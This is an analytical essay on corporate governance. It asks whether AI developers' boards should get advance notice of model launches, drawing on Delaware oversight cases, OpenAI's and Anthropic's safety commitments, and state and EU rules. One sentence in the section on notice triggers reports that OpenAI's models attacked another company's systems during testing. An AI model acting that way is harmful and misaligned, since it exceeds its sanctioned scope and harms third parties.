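The court rejected the directors' argument that they needed no system of their own because government inspectors regularly visited the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that obeying food regulations did not show that the board itself monitored food safety. The court let the suit go forward without deciding whether the directors were liable.

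An AI company could face the same problem if it cited reviews by a management body such as the DSB but the directors had never received the results.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Stockholders had alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not discuss it regularly, and had no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The parties settled two months later. According to Zurn's ruling in a later case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the terms were a payment of $237.5 million to the company, a board safety committee, new reporting requirements, and at least three directors with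 relevant expertise.

Boeing's directors knew that the company was selling the 737 MAX but lacked regular information about whether it was safe. A notification rule that gave directors only a product's name and launch date would leave them in much the same position.

### Officers' duty to report upward

The earlier cases were mainly about directors. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) extended the oversight duty to officers. Stockholders had accused the head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers who run a business full time must either address the warning signs they see or report them upward. The duty usually covers only an officer's own area, but they may not ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law, even in another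 department.

The ruling also draws on agency law. Officers act on the company's behalf, so they must pass on facts they should know may affect its decisions. A chief executive who expects the directors to want a launch delayed therefore has a good reason to tell them about it. This is probably the strongest argument in existing law for prior notice, although the case concerned harassment rather than a launch.

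The duty is weaker than it sounds because an officer is liable for poor oversight only if the officer acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove. The court dismissed the McDonald's suit in March 2023, about five weeks after recognising the duty (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023).

An officer can also fix a problem instead of reporting it, as Mira Murati says she did with the supposed exemption from safety review. That seems to satisfy an officer's duty under *McDonald's*, but the directors would not have learned from it that anyone had claimed a false exemption. A board that wants to hear about such episodes has to adopt its own rule requiring managers to report them.

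### Must an AI developer's board have a safety reporting system?

If an ice cream maker's board must monitor food safety and an aircraft maker's board must monitor airplane safety, it seems to follow that an AI developer's board must monitor the safety of its models. A model that helped someone attack a power grid could do at least as much harm as contaminated ice cream. OpenAI and Anthropic also make severe risks central to how they describe their work, so their directors could hardly claim that model safety was a side issue.

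Commentators mostly agree that the *Caremark* duty of oversight extends to AI. Matera argues that AI does not change the standard, but that boards must build their reporting around AI where it is critical to the business. Bafus and colleagues also treat AI oversight as a natural next step for the doctrine. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that piecemeal controls at the operating level are not enough. Meson (2026) makes the broadest claim in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, calling any decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event".

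Most of these writers are discussing ordinary companies that use AI, and several work for law firms that advise boards on this risk. Their argument applies better to a company whose main product is a frontier model than to a bank with a chatbot. But calling every AI deployment decision a *Caremark* event goes too far, because no court has treated a decision to sell something as a breach of the duty simply because it was risky.

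No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest comparison is cybersecurity. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), which followed a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, the Court of Chancery said that corporate governance must evolve as cyber risks become clear. Bafus and colleagues quote that passage as a sign of where the law is going. But the court dismissed the claim against Marriott's directors, and it did not accept that reports to the board about weak security were red flags.

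Stockholders' $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. The parties settled on the second day, so the trial produced no ruling.

The bar for bad faith is very high, as a second Boeing case showed in August 2026. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the suit. By then, Boeing's board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn wrote that directors who try to run a reasonable monitoring system have met their basic duty. Even gross negligence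 does not make directors liable for failed oversight.

Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as narrowing oversight liability. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, read it as restating the traditional view. The second reading seems better because the ruling relies on a long line of earlier dismissals. Under either reading, it would be hard to win a suit against a developer with a functioning safety committee over one badly handled launch.

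Directors also may not knowingly let a company break the law, but courts give them wide freedom to decide which lawful risks to take. In the 2026 case, Zurn classed an inexperienced workforce and assembly-line delays as business risks, even though stockholders had linked both to manufacturing errors. *Marchand* and the first Boeing case were easier for stockholders partly because regulations already governed food and aircraft safety. Very little law governed how OpenAI tested ChatGPT in 2022, so a court would probably have treated the release as a business decision.

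The decisions that Zurn cites do not draw that distinction consistently. Some require signs of obvious illegality, while another accepts signs that the company was "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". The business-risk defence therefore might not protect a director who ignored convincing evidence that a lawful model was about to cause a catastrophe. The defence will also cover less of what an AI developer does as legislators turn more safety practices into legal duties.

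The argument for a reporting system is convincing, but it doesn't follow that boards must be told about launches in advance. *Marchand* gives boards "great discretion" to design a system that suits their business. Directors could receive a thorough safety report every quarter and still learn from the news about a launch that happened between reports. An oversight suit also seeks compensation for harm to the company. ChatGPT made OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in the world, so even if its directors should have heard about the launch beforehand, a stockholder would have had no loss to sue over.

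### Charities and public benefit corporations

The cases above all involved companies with stockholders, who are the usual plaintiffs in an oversight suit. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and has no stockholders, so state attorneys general enforce its directors' duties instead. They can be formidable, as OpenAI found during its restructuring, but they have many charities to watch and would rarely hear that a board had learned of a product late.

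Directors' duties give a stronger reason for board notice at a charity than at an ordinary company. A charity's directors must serve its purpose, and commercial success does not show that they have done so. If a release endangers the public, the charity's board has failed at its job, even if the release earns profits that might satisfy an ordinary company's stockholders. David Schizer made roughly this point in his testimony for Musk. However, none of the oversight decisions discussed here settles what a charity's directors must monitor, so the comparison with Blue Bell is an argument rather than established law.

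The Delaware Code's main rules on boards apply to corporations without stock unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter may also have the corporation run differently. A charity could therefore put a notice requirement in its charter, where managers could not quietly drop it.

It is hard to see how directors of a public benefit corporation could balance the interests at stake in a launch they didn't know about, and the discretion the July 2026 ruling left them depends on their being informed. But managers ordinarily decide on launches under authority delegated by the board, so a court might find that the directors had made no decision that required balancing.

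The argument that managers must inform the board is stronger at OpenAI Group than at most companies, because its directors' duty to put the mission first on safety and security issues has little effect unless they hear about those issues. Enforcement is again weak. Stockholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2 percent of the shares to sue over the balancing duty, so an employee with only a few shares couldn't sue alone.

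### Does notice make directors easier to sue?

A cautious lawyer might advise directors not to ask for notice, because directors are liable over a red flag only if they knew about it and consciously ignored it. Receiving a notice would prevent them from claiming in their defense that they didn't know.

The second Boeing case gives this objection some support. Stockholders used section 220 to get the board's papers, then devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the reports that directors had received. They sued 25 current and former directors and officers in November 2024, and the suit didn't end until August 2026. One part of the claim failed because the stockholders couldn't show that the directors knew what certain notices from the aviation regulator were about.

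The directors who received all those reports still won. Zurn warned that the stockholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". By contrast, the boards of Blue Bell and of Boeing before the crashes failed to get their cases dismissed because they had allegedly set up no way to learn about safety. The two Boeing suits aren't perfectly comparable, since the first followed 346 deaths and the second none, but the same judge handled both, and the quality of reporting to the board was central each time.

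Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record, as they go, how they deal with the risks that managers report. Good records help directors because courts judge their response leniently. Boeing's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 disclosed that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that training had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. The court did not treat this as a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and keeping the board informed.

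A routine launch notice is much milder than that. It might describe the model, the main test results and the safeguards. A director who read it, asked a sensible question and accepted a reasonable answer would be in a strong legal position even if the model later caused harm. But notices need to be selective. If managers send the board a memo about every minor update, directors can easily miss a serious warning, which will still be on record if someone sues.

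Securities law creates a risk beyond oversight claims in Delaware. In a related federal case about Boeing, securities claims survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. What directors know can make the company's public statements misleading, so a board that receives a troubling notice should compare it with what the company is telling investors.

The objection is strongest when a notice tells directors that a launch would break the law and they do nothing, because the notice would then make them easier to sue. But it also gives them a chance to stop the launch, and anyone who doesn't want that chance should not be a director.

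## What developers' rules and regulators require now

None of the main published rules or laws requires AI developers to give their directors a set number of days' notice before a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but OpenAI has published no deadline for telling the committee about one. At Anthropic, managers must inform the board of their risk decisions promptly after making them. Governments mostly require reports to themselves or the public. The closest they come to requiring board notice is a California rule that developers share employees' safety complaints with directors every quarter.

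### What OpenAI agreed with California

The fullest public account of the SSC's powers is a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on October 27, 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the company's restructuring, based on OpenAI's list of commitments.

Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC at the nonprofit parent, with the powers the nonprofit's board gave it in September 2024. These include oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" across the group. The for-profit company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, and the attorney general must receive a copy.

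The committee's approval right should also give it notice, because managers who need its consent have to tell it their plans. But the right covers only actions "relating to safety and security", and someone has to decide which launches qualify. A manager who saw ChatGPT in 2022 as a new interface on an old model could honestly have decided that it didn't qualify. The right must also be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring, which outsiders know little about.

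Paragraph 10 lets the SSC's chair attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything that managers regularly send that board, plus anything else they send it about AI safety and security. This partly fills the gap in Delaware's inspection law, which lets directors demand only their own corporation's records. But the chair won't learn about a launch this way if managers don't tell the for-profit company's board about it.

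Paragraph 13 may help a chair who already suspects a problem. It requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit the access to research, models and employees that it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. OpenAI probably had the charity's own projects in mind, but the wording seems broad enough to let an SSC member question the staff who tested an unreleased model.

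Paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. Developers' safety policies usually tie precautions to defined levels of dangerous ability, so a dangerous model can pass if a test misses an ability or the company sets the level too high.

The memorandum sets no notice period for launches. Managers who briefed the committee the night before a release would apparently comply with it, although the committee could then halt the release.

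The same document contains a very careful notice clause on another subject. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the for-profit company
- a change to that company's mission
- a material cut in the nonprofit's special shareholder rights, including its sole right to appoint directors
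- a move of either headquarters out of California

Under paragraph 20, a notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts, and the nonprofit must reimburse reasonable costs. A launch rule could use most of these terms.

OpenAI will rarely change hands, but it releases models and features all the time, so a 21-day wait before each release would be a heavy burden. That is a fair reason to shorten the wait for launches or to require it only for important ones, but it doesn't justify having no wait at all.

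OpenAI could put such a rule in its Corporate Governance Guidelines. Under paragraph 7, the for-profit company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend them, so executives could not later weaken a duty to notify the SSC of launches without that approval.

The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over the memorandum. Only the state and the nonprofit are parties to it, so an individual director who learned of a launch late probably could not sue under it. The director could complain to the attorney general's office, which senior managers of the for-profit company have agreed to meet every quarter.

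### Delaware's terms and OpenAI's own policies

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar conditions a day later. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC stays with the nonprofit and can halt releases, and its chair has the same observation rights. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but the announcement doesn't specify how many days.

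Both states wanted at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, to stay off the for-profit company's board. OpenAI had a year to arrange this. The OpenAI Foundation appears to have met the condition in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano.

The duty to brief the SSC on "major model releases" comes from OpenAI's own announcement of September 2024, a year before the agreements with the states. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Under the same announcement, the committee would approve a new framework with clear criteria for launching a model.

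The committee can delay a release only if it is briefed beforehand. OpenAI did not commit to a notice period or define "major", so managers have some freedom over when to brief the committee and whether a release requires a briefing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the Safety Advisory Group, a management body, review the evidence and make a recommendation before the company's leadership decides. The SSC can review the decision and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse the decision. This arrangement also assumes that the SSC knows a decision is under way. OpenAI promises the SSC visibility into the process, which is vaguer than a promise to send it the test results by a certain day.

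According to an unconfirmed report in May 2026, OpenAI had reorganised the SSC. If it did, the reorganisation cannot have changed much, because when the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment that September, Zico Kolter still chaired the committee and it still oversaw safety and security across all of OpenAI.

The report may have confused the SSC with OpenAI's safety staff, whose teams have changed repeatedly. The Next Web lists three that OpenAI has closed: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Those closures could still weaken the SSC, because its members rely on safety staff to notice when a briefing leaves something out.

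### Whether the SSC has real power

Critics doubt that outsiders can learn much from the SSC's formal powers. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* calls OpenAI's formal governance "increasingly opaque". The committee OpenAI announced in May 2024 included five staff members alongside directors, but only two of the five still had similar jobs at the company when the article was published. A former employee also told the author that at some point only one safety-focused official had any real authority.

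The states' agreements address part of this criticism, because the SSC's main powers are now public and California can go to court over them. The committee also appears to have used its powers: Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay. Its remit is also wide. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee was not concerned only with existential risks. The article's examples range from a system that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

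But the contract behind the approval right is still unpublished, and Kolter's testimony does not show how early managers usually inform the committee. The SSC probably has the power to stop a launch it knows about, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge whether it always learns about launches in time.

### Notice to Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's charter requires advance notice to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) rather than the board. Morley and colleagues explain that the notice covers certain board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

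One of these rights had a deadline. Anthropic's 2024 charter required the company to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. Notice on the Thursday evening before a holiday weekend would therefore leave the trustees two working days. The blog AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent, but did not know how much that would burden the company.

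These clauses would not ordinarily cover a product launch. They concern share transfers and actions by the board, whereas executives usually decide when to release a model. The clause on transferring a capable model comes closest, but it presumably covers handing over the model itself, for instance to a buyer, rather than letting customers use it through Anthropic's own service.

### What Anthropic's directors hear, and when

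Anthropic's directors learn about model risks mainly through the company's voluntary safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports described.

Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They also make the "ultimate determination" about the deployment or development plans that depend on it. After that, they must "promptly share" their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the LTBT.

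Anthropic's policy ordinarily gives directors a report after the decision is made, and the company can act on that decision before they have read any of it. The report includes colleagues' criticisms as well as the chief executive's conclusions, which makes it much better than the oral assurances that OpenAI's board reportedly got about GPT-4.

Anthropic used to promise more under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy, which required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share a decision to deploy, and the reports behind it, with the board and the trust before going ahead. This was close to a board notification rule, although it had no minimum notice period. It ended in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes broader reports on a regular schedule rather than with each release. These may well be more informative,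 but directors have lost a useful basis for questioning a particular launch.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This analysis argues that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. A second opinion makes sense here because any developer in a race could use the same argument to justify almost anything.

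GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite, describes the approval rule as covering decisions based partly on marginal risk. Version 3.4 is narrower and doesn't require board approval if the marginal-risk argument plays only a minor role, though the report must still discuss competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. Someone has to judge whether the role was major or minor, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves the report. An officer who is eager to proceed could decide in good faith that the board's consent isn't necessary. The alleged exemption for GPT-4 Turbo raised the same problem, because a manager's classification determined whether anyone else could check.

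Anthropic's policy also leaves a gap in board notification for launches between Risk Reports. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate risk analysis. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish one. The policy requires managers to send Risk Reports to the board, but not these separate analyses, so directors could learn about a powerful new model at the same time as the public.

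That is only the minimum. Anthropic's directors probably hear about major launches at ordinary meetings, and its chief executive and president both sit on the board. But OpenAI's board also included executives in 2022, and their presence did not keep the outside directors informed.

The trustees have a clearer right to hear about plans than the directors do. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to brief the LTBT regularly on developments related to Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests and safeguards. The trustees can also request an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. The policy doesn't promise the board the same briefings, perhaps because Anthropic assumes that directors get them anyway.

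The board does have good rights to be informed after something has gone wrong. Anthropic must update it every quarter on employees' reports of possible breaches of the policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. Employees can report anonymously, and they must be able to send a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director. A channel like this would have been a more reliable way for OpenAI's directors to learn of Microsoft's test in India, though still only after the test had happened.

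### Whether the trust can act on what it hears

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown otherwise. If that is right, advance notice is less useful to the trustees, because managers have less reason to worry about how the trustees will react.

Anthropic's 2024 charter set out the votes needed to change the trust's powers. The requirements became stricter a year after the trust gained its full share of board seats. A change then needed approval from at least three-quarters of the directors, along with either 85 percent of the ordinary voting power or large majorities in several groups of stockholders. AI Lab Watch considered it mildly good news that the charter contained nothing worse, and noted that directors chosen by the trust could block such a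 change. But the charter is only part of the arrangement, and Anthropic had not published the trust's own agreement.

AI Lab Watch also worried about a clause that lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust agreement. A later commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* relayed an independent person's view that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, but had not verified this.

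By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the amended charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Any way to dismantle the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which is unpublished. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trustees can choose.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes the balance of control again. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust will generally keep its power over a majority of the board seats, but the seven co-founders will control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees will get shares with votes on limited matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, repeats this summary almost unchanged.

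Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put more pressure on the structure.

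The trust's designers intended the stockholders' override as a safeguard in case the trustees behaved badly, which is a reasonable precaution with a new and largely untested institution. The trustees still have power, because they can replace a majority of the directors, and founders who overruled them would have to explain why to investors and the public. But trustees who know that the founders and employees can overrule them will be selective about using that power. They might act to stop a plan to abandon the company's mission, but probably not to get two more weeks of testing.

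A majority of directors can order managers to delay a launch, but trustees who object have to persuade the directors or replace them. This is a reason to give launch notices to the directors as well as the trustees.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large developers' frameworks offer directors much less. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have an appropriate corporate governance body decide whether a model's safety case is good enough for general release, but they do not mention the board of Alphabet, the parent company. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework makes staff members responsible for particular risks. Neither Meta's framework nor xAI's gives the board a role in a launch.

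Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 goes slightly further. Executive officers or their delegates decide on deployment, and the whole process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell a director about a particular model before that model is deployed.

Alphabet and Microsoft have some excuse for not telling their full boards about every model, because they sell hundreds of products and the reports would take up most of the board's time. But they could notify a committee of the riskiest launches, and Microsoft already has a board committee that oversees responsible AI.

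### State, European and federal rules

Governments have begun to require developers to report information about advanced models, but mostly to the government itself. A developer could send a regulator everything the law requires without its outside directors knowing anything about the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

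SB 53's whistleblower rules require a large developer to give employees who work on severe risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This legal duty to inform the board about safety doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But it starts only when an employee complains, and a quarterly update can easily arrive after the launch that the employee was worried about.

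Under the law, a company can also make its own notice rule binding. The published framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, and a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that wrote a duty to notify directors into this framework would give the attorney general grounds to act if managers ignored it. Anthropic, however, deals with SB 53's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its voluntary policy, so a promise in the voluntary policy might not have the same legal force.

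New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. This deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but the notice again goes to the government. The act has no equivalent of California's quarterly report to directors.

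The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. The test depends largely on the computing power used in training, so the duty can begin months before release. The Commission might therefore learn about a model well before the developer's outside directors have any right to.

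The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer to involving the board. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on a model, generally by the time they put the model on the European market. They must also assign oversight of systemic risk to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A board with this responsibility needs information, but the code sets no deadline for telling it about a launch.

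In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three main proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations but has no binding federal safety standards.

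These proposals mainly concern what the government may learn and stop, and none of them is law. An approval requirement could still help directors indirectly. A company would have to prepare an application before each important release, and its board could require a copy. That would take almost no extra work, and managers would be taking a serious risk if they gave the board a more favorable account than they gave the regulator.

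### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules. "Power" means what the recipient can do under that rule, apart from any general powers it has.

| Rule | Event | Who hears | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announcement, 2024 | Major model releases | SSC | No period stated | Delay the release |
| California Attorney General memorandum, paragraphs 9 and 11 | Actions relating to safety and security, including releases | SSC | No period stated | Approve; require safeguards; halt |
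| Same memorandum, paragraph 19 | Change of control, mission, nonprofit's rights or headquarters | California's attorney general | At least 21 days before | Demand information; hire experts |
| Delaware Department of Justice terms | Significant governance changes | Delaware's attorney general | In advance; no number of days given | None stated |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Management's decisions on severe risks | SSC | No period stated | SSC can review; board can reverse |
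| Anthropic's 2024 charter, per AI Lab Watch | Transfer of at least half the voting power | LTBT | Five calendar days before | Time to intervene |
| Anthropic policy, ordinary Risk Report | Approval of the report | Board and LTBT | Promptly afterwards | LTBT can request outside review |
| Same policy, where marginal risk plays a major role | Decision to go ahead | Board and LTBT | Before approval | Approve or refuse |
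| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks, 2025 | No board notice of launches | – | – | – |
| Microsoft framework, 2025 | No specific launch notice | Board has general oversight | No period stated | None stated |
| SB 53, model reports | New frontier model | Public | Before or at release | None |
| SB 53, employee reports | Employee's safety complaint | Officers and directors | At least quarterly | None stated |
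| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | New York State | Within 72 hours | State enforcement |
| EU Code of Practice | Model put on the EU market | AI Office | Generally by market release | Commission enforcement under the AI Act |

In the table, only the rules for notifying a state attorney general or Anthropic's trustees require a fixed number of days' notice before an event. This may be because those recipients had to bargain for their rights, while a board can demand notice from its own managers at any time. But OpenAI's directors could have demanded notice in 2022 and apparently did not, so it is safer to set a written deadline in advance.

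## Choosing the events that trigger notice

A rule requiring notice only before public releases would have missed several of the AI events that directors most needed to hear about in 2026. OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems while staff were still testing them. Anthropic decided that it had met a safety threshold because of progress it expected, and did not tie the decision to any release. Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies held internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A workable rule needs a few overlapping triggers, so that if one misses an event, another will probably cover it.

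A trigger for notifying the board can be less precise than a trigger for halting a launch. A false alarm only means that managers write an unnecessary memo and directors read it, whereas a mistaken halt could set the company back months. Much of the published debate about measuring AI progress concerns limits on development, but some measures that would make poor limits are still adequate triggers for notice.

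### New models and changes to existing ones

The first release of a new model obviously should trigger notice, but it is hard to decide what counts as new. Managers choose the names, which are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In October 2024, Anthropic released a considerably improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with a test feature that let the model operate a computer. The model kept the name of the version it replaced, though users began calling it Claude 3.6, so a rule that applied only to new names would not have required notice.

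A safer wording would require notice before the company releases any model that it presents as a new version, or that replaces the model customers get by default. The second condition matters because a company can swap the model behind a product overnight.

The rule also has to define when a model counts as released. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet. Managers are reluctant to delay a launch they have announced, so the company should notify its board before the public announcement or the first outside use, whichever comes first.

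Sometimes a change to an existing model matters more than a new version. "Substantial modification" is too vague on its own, because a manager who wants to ship a change will usually think it is small. A list works better. Managers could notify the board before any change that:

- lets the model act on outside systems, for example by browsing the web, running code or buying things
- gives it a new kind of input or output, such as images or speech
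- loosens or removes a safeguard
- lets customers retrain it

Any list of triggering events will go out of date, so the rule could also cover any other change that a member of the safety staff asks in writing to add. This would give the decision to someone with less interest in the launch date. The list could also include any decision that a new version or feature can skip its safety review, given the disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo.

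### An old model with a new audience

ChatGPT shows why a board may need notice when a company releases an existing model in a new way. It opened GPT-3.5 to the general public. The model had already been available for months, as Bret Taylor and Larry Summers pointed out, but its users were mostly software developers, who reached it through their own programs or a testing page. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Altman announced that it had a million users.

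The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who uses it and for what. A developer who got a confident, false medical answer on a testing page would probably ignore it, but a worried parent who got the same answer in what felt like a conversation might act on it. Students could also now hand in the model's essays, and scammers could use it to polish their messages, without writing any code or needing a more capable model.

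The launch also meant that OpenAI had to pay for the computers that served all those free users, and it gave competitors a reason to rush out their own products. A charity whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity had to care about a race, even one started by a fairly harmless product.

OpenAI had further trained a version of GPT-3.5 to make it good at conversation, and it is debatable whether that produced a new model. A trigger based on the audience makes it unnecessary to settle that question.

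The rule should depend on who will be able to use the product, because managers know that but can only guess how many people will use it. A numerical threshold, such as any launch that managers expect to reach a million people, would have failed for ChatGPT, because by Taylor and Summers's account nobody could have known how popular it would become. Managers could instead notify the board each time a model or feature moves from staff to selected outsiders, from selected outsiders to paying customers, or from paying customers to anyone.

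The events that trigger notice should include release to selected outsiders, which is easy to leave out. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its unusual hacking ability to secure their own software. This was one of the most important releases of the year despite its tiny audience, and a rule that began with general availability would not have covered it.

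Forecasts of use still matter after launch. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments, including a model's current and expected applications and trends in its use. A board could ask managers for similar reports. If a product has ten times as many users as managers forecast, they should report to the directors again, even though this second report comes too late to be prior notice.

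### Computing power

Governments often define advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and a common threshold is 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, initially required reporting at that level, as Kolt and colleagues describe, and California's SB 53 uses the same number. A notice rule based on such a threshold would inform directors very early, because managers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts. An auditor could also check the number of operations against the company's computing records.

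A trigger at 10^26 would now miss most of the models from at least one leading developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less compute than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of them used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

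However, the word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in that discussion, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26. If so, the trigger would have covered some of Anthropic's strongest models but missed most of its launches.

Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient every year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The board would have to cut the threshold by five-sixths every year to keep covering equally capable models.

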